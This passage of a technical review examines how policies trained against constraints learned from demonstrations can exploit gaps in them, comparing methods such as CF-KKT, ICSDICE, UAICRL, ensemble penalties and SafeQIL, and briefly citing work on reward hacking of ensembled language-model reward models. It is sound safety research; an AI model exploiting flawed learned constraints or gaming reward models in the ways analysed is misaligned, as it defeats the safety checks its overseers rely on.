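Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler setting, in which the learner knows the form of the rule and must find only one number. They used the KKT conditions with a single demonstration per task and no invented runs. They recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly for a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, but found 0.0484 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot.

The other two robots had to stay in front of the line x = −3. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues placed the line at −2.98, and a version of ICSDICE with the same form of rule placed it at −1.23, which forbids a wide strip of safe ground. On an Ant task, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of −2.05 forbids about one unit of safe ground. The ICSDICE estimate of −3.99 leaves about one unit of forbidden ground open, which a policy that gains by moving backwards could exploit.

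### Higher returns in the mazes

Four simulated mazes provide the clearest evidence that missing a constraint can bring extra reward. At each step, an agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, and it must avoid obstacles that the learner is not given. CF-KKT received about 30,000 expert transitions per maze. ICSDICE and SMODICE also received 7,000 transitions that could include violations. SMODICE is an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a map of forbidden areas.

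For each method, a planner found a route through the cells that the learned map allowed, and a controller followed it. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with those of an oracle planner, which used the true map. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of time steps spent inside a real obstacle.

| Maze | True map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2 (1.8%) | −55.6 (4.2%) | −45.8 (17.4%) | −47.1 (17.5%) |
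| Wide | −70.2 (3.2%) | −68.5 (8.5%) | −63.4 (20.0%) | −58.2 (22.6%) |
| Disk | −48.5 (0.0%) | −48.3 (8.0%) | −47.1 (14.0%) | −46.4 (18.1%) |
| Zigzag | −68.3 (6.0%) | −62.4 (9.3%) | −56.4 (20.9%) | −45.6 (23.0%) |

Every learned map led to a higher return and more violations than the true map. Among the learned maps, those that led to higher returns also led to more violations, apart from a near-tie on Obstacle. CF-KKT came closest to the true map on both measures, although its violation rate varied a lot between runs (4.2 ± 6.8% on Obstacle and 8.5 ± 12.1% on Wide).

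The oracle's return only roughly approximates J_safe. Its controller cuts corners, which explains the oracle's violations, and a different controller might safely get a higher return. But all four columns use the same planner and controller, so the differences between them come from the maps.

A policy can earn a lower return than the oracle and still be unsafe. On Obstacle, the imitation method IQ-Learn, which learns a policy without any map, earned only −89.7 and spent 12.4% of its time in the obstacle.

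### Exploited or merely misplaced?

A learned map can be wrong without a policy exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the area that both the learned and the true map forbid by the area that at least one forbids. The average was 0.71 for CF-KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. Because the methods score cells on different scales, they counted the 15% of cells with the highest scores on each learned map as forbidden. The comparison therefore tests whether a method finds the right places, but not whether its own threshold forbids the right amount. If an obstacle covered 10% of a maze, even a perfect ranking would score 0.67.

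On Obstacle, CF-KKT scored 0.59 and ICSDICE 0.28. If the real obstacle also covers 15% of that maze, the ICSDICE map leaves about 57% of the obstacle open and forbids an equal area of safe ground. For CF-KKT the figure is about 26%.

Forbidding safe ground lengthens routes and lowers the return. Since the return still rose, the shortcuts through real obstacles must have gained more than the detours lost. The planned routes also stay within what the learned map allows. This fits exploitation, but it is unclear whether the coverage requirement is met, because the extra data for ICSDICE may have included visits to the cells it misjudged. One could test how much the search for reward adds to the entries into obstacles by comparing the planned routes with random allowed routes on the same map, as Wachi and colleagues did in their simulation. If the random routes entered obstacles just as often,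 the map would have obstacles in the wrong places, but the planner would not be making things worse.

### Robot tasks that do not fit the pattern

The five robot tasks come from the ICSDICE benchmark. Both methods learned from about 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 suboptimal ones. Zhang and colleagues trained every method's final policy on both datasets, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint forbade. Violations are the number of steps that break the rule per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten runs.

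| Task | True rule | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Return, ICSDICE | Return, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | forward speed up to 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 1,257 | 1,130 |
| BlockedAnt | limit on the speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 2,265 | 2,449 |
| BlockedHopper | limit on the angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 420 | 454 |
| HalfCheetah | stay in front of x = −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | higher | 2,338 |
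| Walker with speed limit | forward speed up to 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | higher | 410 |

In the two tasks with a speed limit, the reward increases with forward speed, so breaking the limit directly raises the return. ICSDICE had both more violations and higher returns in these tasks.

In BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, by contrast, CF-KKT cut violations by more than 80% with a slightly higher average return. The increase is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that the return did not fall. If the ICSDICE policies had earned much of their reward through violations, removing most of them should have lowered the return. A misplaced constraint is a more likely explanation for the violations, since it would keep some forbidden transitions in the training data and discard useful safe ones. The policies also learned only from recorded transitions, so they had little opportunity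 to discover an untried shortcut.

A test with parts of CF-KKT switched off gives an extreme example of violations that bring no reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the invented runs alone, it ranked safe and unsafe states well but forbade every transition in the suboptimal data. The resulting policy on BlockedAnt earned only 276 and broke the rule in 163 steps, probably because the constraint left it almost nothing to learn from. When they used the KKT conditions alone, the network allowed too much on four of the five tasks. The full method was the closest overall, though it was too strict on all five. On BlockedHopper it allowed 24% of the suboptimal transitions, while the true rule allows 45%.

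On HalfCheetah, the full method's learned constraint ranked safe and unsafe states almost perfectly and was stricter than the true rule. The policy still broke the true rule in 54 steps per episode, so most of those violations probably came from policy training rather than the learned constraint.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a learned one, violations rose from 15 to 89 on BlockedAnt and from 74 to 138 on Walker. Training the reward network to match the slopes of the true reward as well as its values reduced these to 67 and 100, but that requires the true reward function, which a learner with an unknown reward doesn't have. Windows of 12 or 48 steps led to more violations on average than windows of 24. Flagging the top quarter of variants whether or not they beat the expert also raised the average.

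Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, differentiable reward, that its loss weights depend on the environment, and that its KKT loss does not link time steps. They also note that the invented runs depend on how well the dynamics model works away from the demonstrations. Every invented run starts at an expert's state and lasts only 24 steps, so a shortcut that takes longer to reach may never appear.

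## Uncertainty penalties and ensembles of constraint networks

If a shortcut never appears in the training data, the network's score for it is an extrapolation. Several methods try to measure how uncertain such a score is. Some then add training data where the uncertainty is high. Others replace the network's best estimate with a stricter value. A third group adds an uncertainty penalty to the learned cost, which keeps the policy away from places where the uncertainty is high.

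In the three-route example, the untried shortcut C had a learned cost of 0.05, below the budget of 0.1. A cautious estimate or an uncertainty penalty can raise that cost above 0.1 without any samples from C. Extra training data helps only if it covers C or something the network treats as similar.

### A distribution instead of a single score

In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the single score with a probability distribution over scores. For each state-action pair, their network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean a/(a + b). Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, who also use Beta distributions, explain that a − 1 and b − 1 act like counts of allowed and forbidden examples. Beta(190, 10) and Beta(19, 1) both have a mean of 0.95, but the first corresponds to much more evidence, and its standard deviation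 is 0.015 instead of 0.048.

For continuous states the exact distribution is too hard to compute. The method therefore uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match within a simpler family. Training maximises

E_q[log p(demonstrations | ζ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q stands for the learned Beta distributions and p for a prior chosen in advance. The first term is the likelihood from the 2021 method, averaged over possible scores. The second measures how far the learned distributions have moved from the prior. It takes the place of the regulariser, and it restrains the spread of the scores as well as their level.

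The policy still needs one number for each step or trajectory. According to Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, earlier methods that learn distributions, including this one, return the mean, which discards the information about uncertainty. For example, Beta(19, 1) and Beta(190, 10) both give C a learned cost of 0.05, and the policy takes C in both cases.

Liu and colleagues instead attribute their method's caution to the agent having to satisfy all the sampled constraints. Such a requirement would make the agent more cautious, because among ten scores drawn from Beta(19, 1), the chance that at least one implies a cost above 0.1 is about 77%. But the solver limits an average cost. If it draws a new score independently at each step, the expected cost is the same as if it used the mean score.

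The spread is also unreliable at C. The KL term sums only over state-action pairs in the training data, so the network also extrapolates a and b for unvisited pairs. If C resembles A, the network may well return a narrow distribution at C.

An exact calculation would behave differently. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a Bayesian method for discrete states that updates a prior probability for each possible set of forbidden states. In the two-bridges example, ten experts who avoid the slow ford provide almost no evidence about whether it is forbidden. A prior probability of 0.5 that it is forbidden rises only to about 0.502, so the mean cost stays near 0.5 and a small budget excludes the ford. With a prior of 0.01, the mean cost stays near 0.01 and the ford remains open. The mean can therefore protect a policy where there is no data, but only if the prior already gives "forbidden"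 a high enough probability. The minimal-constraint principle amounts to a prior that favours "allowed".

The variational method nevertheless did better than the 2021 method on most tasks in the benchmark, which was published at a conference in 2023. The table shows the share of 100 test runs that had a violation and the average reward collected before any violation.

| Task | Violations, 2021 method | Violations, variational | Reward, 2021 method | Reward, variational |
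|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Highway, speed limit | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Highway, minimum distance | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

As in the 2021 experiments, the reward in the five robot tasks encourages the forbidden behaviour, so the learner tries it and the network gets samples of it. These results are evidence that the method fits such samples better, but they don't show how it scores hazardous behaviour that nobody has tried.

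### Reading the score at a chosen confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues replace the mean with a low quantile. The user chooses a confidence level ξ, and the score of a trajectory becomes

ζ*(τ) = F⁻¹(1 − ξ)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the trajectory's Beta distribution. At 90% confidence this is the 10% quantile, the value that the true score exceeds with probability 0.9. For Beta(19, 1) it is 0.886, which gives a learned cost of 0.114 and puts C over the budget of 0.1. For Beta(190, 10) it is about 0.93, and the cost of 0.07 is still acceptable. The quantile thus separates two routes that the mean treats as equal.

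The quantile replaces the score in both the likelihood and the policy's constraint. To find a and b, the network compares a trajectory with each expert trajectory and adds to the two counts after each comparison. If a trajectory resembled none of the demonstrations and added nothing to either count, its distribution would be Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, and its cost at 90% confidence would be 0.9. This is a sensible default for unfamiliar routes. However, the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and C is a problem because it looks like A.

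In tests on five robot tasks with random noise in the movements, each repeated 50 times, a confidence of 70% brought the violation rate below 30% in every task except Pendulum. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues then varied the confidence on Walker between 30% and 90%, using 150 demonstrations, and found that higher confidence reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence fixed at 80%, reward was higher with 300 demonstrations than with 100, and violations still ended below 20%. A user can therefore set the confidence and reward they need, and keep collecting demonstrations until the policy meets both.

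A confidence of 70% refers to whether the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, so it does not limit violations to 30%. A policy under a constraint that is too loose might violate the true one in every run, and a policy under a perfect constraint might still violate it because of noise. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues list the lack of any guarantee against true violations among the limitations.

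The confidence also applies to one trajectory at a time, whereas a policy chooses among many. If 20 routes each have an independent 10% chance of being scored too generously, there is an 88% chance that at least one is, and the policy will favour that route if its reward is high. Keeping this chance to 5% would require about 99.7% confidence for each route. A similar caveat applies to the calibration test, which used 250 safe and 250 unsafe simulated trajectories. The confidence-aware method was better calibrated than the variational one in four of the five tasks, but a policy that searches for errors selects trajectories differently from such a test.

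### Adding data where the network is unsure

Xu and Liu (2024) use uncertainty mainly to improve the training. Their method, UAICRL, applies dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and so produces M slightly different versions of it. The epistemic uncertainty about a trajectory is then the mutual information

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction of each version)

where H is entropy, which is highest when a score is 0.5. If two versions both give a score of 0.5, the two terms are equal and I is zero: the outcome is uncertain, but the versions agree about that. If one version gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each version is nearly certain, and I is about 0.64.

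UAICRL subtracts a multiple of I from the training objective. Xu and Liu argue that the first entropy falls to zero once the dataset contains the trajectory and its label, so they generate more labelled trajectories instead of computing that term. One generator learns from the experts' data and produces trajectories labelled as allowed, while another learns from the learner's data and produces trajectories labelled as forbidden. Each generator picks actions in proportion to a learned flow that leads towards the final states of the recorded trajectories.

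Each trajectory's label depends on which generator produced it, since no one checks the trajectory against the true constraint. In the three-route example, all routes end at the same goal, so the experts' generator could produce a run over C. That run would be labelled allowed, which would make the error worse. The entropy term that remains in the objective counteracts this by pushing scores on unfamiliar trajectories towards 0.5, because a learned cost of 0.5 is far over a small budget.

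A separate part of UAICRL handles randomness in the environment. It limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average total cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. On the icy bridge, where one crossing in a hundred has a cost of 1, the average cost is 0.01, but the average over the worst quarter of crossings is 0.04. A budget of 0.02 would therefore allow the crossing if it applied to the average cost, but not if it applied to the conditional value at risk.

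Xu and Liu tested the method on three 7×7 grids where the environment occasionally replaces the agent's move with a random one. The table shows how often policies violated the constraint.

| Grid | Chance of a random move | 2021 method | Variational | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53% | 35% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | 1% | 63% | 45% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 27% | 28% | 7% |
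| 3 | 0.1% | 73% | 53% | 38% |

Random moves cause some of these violations. In a run of ten moves, the chance of at least one random move is about 10% at the higher noise level and 1% at the lower. Only some random moves lead into a forbidden cell, so noise can account for part of UAICRL's 9% on the second grid but hardly any of its 38% on the third.

The results on robots, averaged over four training runs, were more mixed:

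| Task | 2021 method | Variational | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| Ant | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| Pendulum | 93% | 91% | 52% |

UAICRL collected the most reward before a violation in all five tasks, but it clearly reduced violations only on HalfCheetah and Pendulum. Noise matters more here because it disturbs every step. Some policies violated the constraint even when Xu and Liu gave them the true one, so a better constraint network could not have prevented those violations. Limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average usually reduced them.

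To test the parts of the method separately, Xu and Liu removed the generated trajectories in one version and the risk measure in another. Both versions generally beat the older methods. The generated trajectories made a clear difference on HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker, but little on Swimmer and Pendulum, where the recorded data cover more of the state space because there are fewer state variables. The improvement on Pendulum therefore probably comes mostly from the risk measure, which addresses randomness rather than missing data.

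In the grid constraint maps, the 2021 method marked several safe cells as forbidden, and UAICRL marked fewer of them. In Xu and Liu's example, the experts' generator produced a route that was missing from the demonstrations, and training on such routes corrected cells that the network had wrongly marked as forbidden. The maps suggest that generated trajectories reduce over-constraint, but they do not test for exploitation.

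Later work has looked for more informative data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that repeatedly picks a start and a goal for which a new demonstration would reduce uncertainty about the constraint, then asks the expert for it. With the two bridges, such a method could ask for a trip on which the ford is the fastest route. If the expert still went over the bridge, the trip would provide the evidence that the original demonstrations lacked. This requires an expert who is available during training, while the method of Zhang and colleagues needs only simulated variants of the old demonstrations.

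### The penalty rule

An ensemble offers a simple way to keep a policy away from uncertain places. One trains M constraint networks separately, from different random starting parameters, and uses the penalised cost

mean(ĉ₁, …, ĉ_M) + k × standard deviation(ĉ₁, …, ĉ_M)

in place of the learned cost. The number k sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five networks give C learned costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.24. The mean is 0.07, which is within the budget of 0.1. But the one high estimate raises the standard deviation to 0.086, so with k = 1 the penalised cost is 0.156 and the policy may not take C. Any k above about 0.35 would also rule out C.

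Now suppose the five costs for C are 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, while the true cost is 1. The mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is only 0.006, and the penalised cost is 0.056. C passes because all five networks make the same error. Excluding it would take a k of about 8. But if the costs for the experts' own route A were 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, any k above 5.2 would forbid A, so no value of k would allow A and exclude C.

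Some methods use the highest cost in the ensemble instead of a penalised mean. In these examples the highest costs are 0.24 and 0.06, which lead to the same verdicts. With five networks, the highest cost can never exceed the mean plus two standard deviations, so a penalised mean with k = 2 is always at least as strict.

Penalising uncertainty in a learned constraint is an older idea than most of the neural methods above. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) learned constraints for a simulated car, a quadrotor and a robot arm using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. Their planner accepts only trajectories that meet a chosen probability of being safe. With the usual settings, the standard deviation grows with distance from the data,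 so the planner treats an unfamiliar route as riskier. The members of an ensemble of neural networks may also differ far from the data, but nothing in their training makes them do so.

### Errors that all the networks share

Constraint networks in an ensemble are prone to making the same mistake because they usually share an architecture, demonstrations and a bias toward "allowed". If C resembles A in the inputs they all receive, they are all likely to score C as safe. Dropout is even more prone to this problem because the networks it samples share most of their parameters.

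Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models for language models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained (the initial training on text) with different random seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the later fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles only reduced reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

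Errors shared by all members of an ensemble matter more when a policy optimises against it, because the uncertainty penalty does not catch them. In the earlier calculation with 500 unsafe routes, each wrongly scored as safe with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one passes was 99%. Suppose a route passes an ensemble only if every member wrongly scores it as safe, and one error in five is common to all members. The chance then falls to about 63%. If all errors were independent between networks, it would be almost zero. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends far more on how its members differ than on how many there are.

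One way to make the networks in an ensemble really differ is to pair each with its own learner. Networks trained on the trajectories of a single learner all have the same training coverage. If each of five learners has a 20% chance of trying C during training, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. If the network paired with that learner gives C a cost of 0.95 and the other four give it 0.05, the mean is 0.23, which is over the budget even without a penalty. Much of this gain comes from broader coverage, though, and one network trained on the pooled trajectories of all five learners might do as well.

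### Ensembles in recent safe reinforcement learning

The closest recent match to the penalty rule is a method called SOOPER, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It is meant for robots that must stay safe while they learn. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and the standard deviation across their predictions, σ, measures the epistemic uncertainty. SOOPER then estimates future costs with

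c(s, a) + k‖σ(s, a)‖

in place of the cost alone. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to the penalised estimate of what is still to come if a known cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over at once.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay within a known multiple of σ of the mean prediction everywhere. The calibration assumption fails in the shared-error example. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy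 without exceeding the budget.

SOOPER also uses σ with the opposite sign. In simulated runs, the policy gets a bonus for reaching uncertain states, because data from those states improve the model. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) similarly uses uncertainty in its value estimates to guide exploration, while limiting the cost of exploring. Such a bonus makes sense when visiting a state reveals its true cost. When the constraint is learned from demonstrations, visiting C gives no cost signal, only another sample of something the learner did and the experts did not.

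*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) estimates an action's future cost as the highest prediction from an ensemble of cost critics. The policy adapts to a new task from its recent history, without changing its parameters, and a shield reweights its candidate actions. If an action's predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ. An excess of 1 cuts the weight to 37%, and an excess of 3 cuts it to 5%, so the shield discourages risky actions but never rules them out.

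In all of these systems, the agent observes the cost during training rather than learning a constraint from demonstrations. Their results therefore do not show whether an ensemble prevents a policy from exploiting a constraint learned from demonstrations, but they make it plausible that a penalty can work when the ensemble's uncertainty is accurate. A test for learned constraints would train an ensemble on demonstrations, freeze it, change the reward so that a hazard absent from the demonstrations becomes attractive, and compare true violations with and without the penalty.

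### How strong the penalty should be

The theoretical value of k for SOOPER is very large. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and to 1 plus the square root of the number of state variables, and inversely proportional to the noise. With γ = 0.99, 18 state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, k is about 5,200. With k that large, a standard deviation of 0.00002 in a single step would use up a budget of 0.1. This value guarantees safety under worst-case assumptions but helps little in choosing a practical one.

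A confidence level is easier to interpret. For Beta(19, 1), the 90% quantile rule gives the same cost as the mean plus about 1.3 standard deviations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues found that levels of 70% to 80% best balanced violations and reward in their tasks. But they could measure violations because they had written the true constraint.

When the true constraint is unknown, demonstrations can set an upper limit on k. Some demonstrations are held back from training, and k is raised until the penalised cost starts to forbid them, which in the example above happens at k = 5.2 for route A. Beyond that point, the penalty rules out behaviour that the experts considered safe, and if it rules out every route, no policy can meet the budget. Demonstrations cannot set a lower limit, because they contain no violations that a small k would let through.

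The reward lost to caution depends on what lies in the uncertain region. Forbidding C loses 3 units of reward if C is safe, but no reward that a safe policy could have earned if C is dangerous. An ensemble cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can stricter approaches such as that of Papadopoulos and Vouros, which keeps the estimated value of undemonstrated behaviour below that of demonstrated behaviour.

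The effect on return varies widely between tasks. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, the shield reduced the average cost on HalfCheetah by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell by 39%, from 253 to 154. On Ant, the cost fell by 74% and the return rose by 31%. These figures compare a policy with and without the whole shield, so they do not isolate the effect of the ensemble. Kwon and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah did worse because the model's prediction errors were largest there, which can make the shield too cautious.

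They also varied the budget. The shield kept the average cost within most budgets. Violations came mainly at budgets near zero, where even a small error in the predicted cost is enough to exceed the limit. Most methods that learn constraints from demonstrations use budgets this small.

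## Detecting states outside the demonstrations

An uncertainty penalty fails when all the constraint networks make the same error. An out-of-distribution detector is a separate model that estimates only whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In the three-route example, it might flag the untried shortcut C even though every constraint network gives C a low cost.

### What a detector measures

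A density detector estimates how common states like the current one are in the data, and flags the current state if they are rare. A distance detector measures how far the state is from the nearest recorded one. A reconstruction detector compresses a state into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, usually badly if the state is unlike those it was trained on. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the experts' states from the learner's.

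An ideal discriminator, like the plain classifiers used as constraints, gives a score of 0.5 to states that the experts and the learner visit equally often. Neither has visited the ford in the two-bridges example. The distance from the ford to the nearest recorded state is large, and an accurate density estimate there would be low. But the discriminator had no samples there, so its score is an extrapolation, like the constraint network's.

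When the detector flags a state as unfamiliar, the system can forbid it, lower its estimated value so that the policy goes there only for a large reward, or hand control to a fallback policy that returns to familiar states. All three responses treat unfamiliar states as suspect, but familiarity doesn't determine whether a state is safe. A footbridge that opened last week may be safe even though it is unfamiliar. If a lion moves onto the upper bridge and the detector receives only the traveller's position, it will still treat the bridge as familiar despite the new danger.

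### SafeQIL and the problem of uncertain scores

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, lowers the value of unfamiliar states without learning a cost function or using a budget. They motivate it with two objections to the likelihood used in the 2021 method. Because a trajectory's score is the product of its step scores, one unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score, which makes the policy too cautious. But training may also push the policy toward a trajectory with a high reward even when some of its step scores are only about 0.5.

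To check the second objection, suppose route C had a score of 0.5 instead of 0.95. With β = 1, its weight in the likelihood would be 0.5 × e¹³, about ten times that of the experts' route A, because a score of 0.5 offsets only 0.69 units of reward. However, the 2021 method also limits the policy's expected cost. A score of 0.5 means a learned cost of 0.5, five times the budget in that example, so a solver that enforces the budget would exclude C. The objection therefore applies to the likelihood and to policies that have not yet met their budget. Scores wrongly close to 1 are a greater risk for a converged policy.

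SafeQIL works with Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At each step it replaces the task reward r with the mixture

φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

where φ(s) is the discriminator's estimate that the state belongs to the demonstrations. The second part is a penalty, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A familiar state with φ near 1 earns almost the full task reward. At φ = 0.5 the policy gets half the task reward minus 0.35, and at φ = 0.01 it gets almost nothing from the task and a penalty of about 4.6.

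Under this formula, familiar states look more uncertain as the learner gets better at imitating the experts. If the learner behaved exactly like the experts, an ideal discriminator would give 0.5 along their shared path, and the mixture would be negative wherever the task reward per step is below 0.69. SafeQIL counteracts this with another training term that fits the values of demonstrated actions to the task reward alone.

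### The bound on unfamiliar values

Papadopoulos and Vouros also prove a theorem about state-action pairs outside the demonstration support. It states that, for any policy π,

Q(s, a) under π ≤ the smallest Q(s_D, a_D) under the experts' policy

where the minimum is over the closest demonstrated states that π can reach afterwards. The theorem assumes that φ is exactly 0 or 1 and that the reward for being outside the support is never positive. The argument also takes task rewards to be non-negative. A step outside the support then earns no more than any demonstrated step. Once the policy returns to the support, the proof takes it that the policy can do no better than the experts.

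That last step requires experts who are optimal from every state they visited. The bound also depends on where the policy returns. Suppose the policy leaves the support for one step with a reward of 0, then returns to a state from which the experts earn 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 9.9, and the bound holds. If it instead returns half the time to that state and half the time to one from which they earn 2, its value is 5.94, which is above the smaller of the two states' values. The theorem is therefore most reliable when the policy always returns to the same state.

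The algorithm does not satisfy the assumptions anyway. Its discriminator gives probabilities, for which Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may fail, and several of the tested policies ended with a negative total reward, so task rewards can be negative too. SafeQIL therefore encourages the bound through a training loss:

(1 − φ(s)) × max(0, Q(s, a) − Q̂)²

Here Q̂ is the estimated value of a matching demonstrated state and action. The loss is zero when the unfamiliar action has no higher value than the demonstrated one.

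The paper describes the match as the "closest" demonstrated state, but its formula selects the least similar one, the state with the lowest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. This may be a mistake in the formula, for instance if the program computes cosine distance, which is lowest for the best match. If the program follows the formula as written, the bound comes from a demonstrated state that has little in common with the state in question.

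The bound may matter less than the penalty. We can treat each route in the example as a single step and set Q̂ to 10, the value of A. If the discriminator gives C a score of 0.5, the mixed reward lowers C's value from 13 to 6.2, which is below Q̂, so the bound has no effect. If C resembles A and gets a score of 0.95, the mixed reward lowers its value only to 12.3. The bound then applies, but its weight is only 0.05, so it lowers the value to 12.2, and the policy still takes C because A is worth only 10.

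### Results on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that records safety costs. For each task, a person steered the robot by keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. They trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested each trained policy for 40 episodes. The table shows average cost, with average reward in brackets.

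| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |
| 2021 method, settings A | 62.6 (23.2) | 177.9 (28.4) | 222.0 (0.3) | 203.1 (0.0) |
| 2021 method, settings B | 42.8 (−0.5) | 34.1 (8.2) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 178.8 (1.2) |
| Variational, settings B | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
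| Imitation (SAC-GAIL) | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| SAC, no constraint | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |
| PPO, no constraint, settings A | 61.0 (23.6) | 250.4 (43.2) | 460.5 (11.7) | 316.5 (0.4) |
| PPO, no constraint, settings B | 57.2 (26.7) | 408.7 (32.6) | 431.8 (11.7) | 238.6 (0.7) |
| Human | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL and the imitation method build on SAC, and the two constraint-learning methods build on PPO; both are standard training algorithms. On PointGoal, where the robot drives to a goal among obstacles, the 2021 method with settings A performed almost the same as PPO with no constraint, so its learned constraint apparently had little effect. SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% compared with plain SAC, but it also reduced the reward by 81%.

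On PointGoal, the 2021 method earned twice the human's reward at a far higher cost, as expected if its policy exploited the learned constraint. But the paper does not report learned costs, so the policy may instead have exceeded its learned budget. It is also doubtful that the coverage requirement was met, because an unconstrained policy runs into these obstacles constantly, so the learner had probably visited many such states while the network was training.

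On CarButton and CarPush, exploitation is unlikely for any method that used the demonstrations. The human incurred no cost, so the highest reward of any safe policy, J_safe, is at least the human's average reward. None of these methods reached that average, so their violations did not bring more reward than a safe policy could get. The same is true of SafeQIL's violations on PointGoal. These violations probably came from policies that never learned to do the task safely.

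The comparison also depends on tuning. Papadopoulos and Vouros chose settings that improved the balance between true cost and reward, including a separate regularisation strength for the discriminator on each task. Someone with only demonstrations could not tune this way because they could not measure the true cost.

They also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on PointGoal:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
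|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34.2 ± 2.7 |
| Without the bound | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29.0 ± 14.0 |
| Without matching by similarity | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 19.1 |
| Without the penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45.0 ± 5.0 |
| Without the demonstration term | −3.7 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 3.8 |

Without the bound, the average cost was lower but varied far more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the bound makes training more consistent. With only three runs per version, the results do not show that the bound reduces violations. The evidence for the penalty is clearer, since removing it raised the cost by about 11. The version without the demonstration term had the lowest cost in the table but also a negative reward, which illustrates that a policy can keep its cost low by achieving very little.

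SafeQIL did not become safer with more demonstrations, even though they should enlarge the set of familiar states. With 320 demonstrations instead of 40, its cost rose from 34.2 to 43.9 on PointGoal and from 57.2 to 77.3 on CarPush. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, pairing similar states with conflicting actions.

### Latent safety filters

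Robots that work from camera images need to judge whether two images show similar situations. A world model can compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how an action will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to check each action that another policy proposes. If failure seems unavoidable from the predicted next state, a fallback policy takes over.

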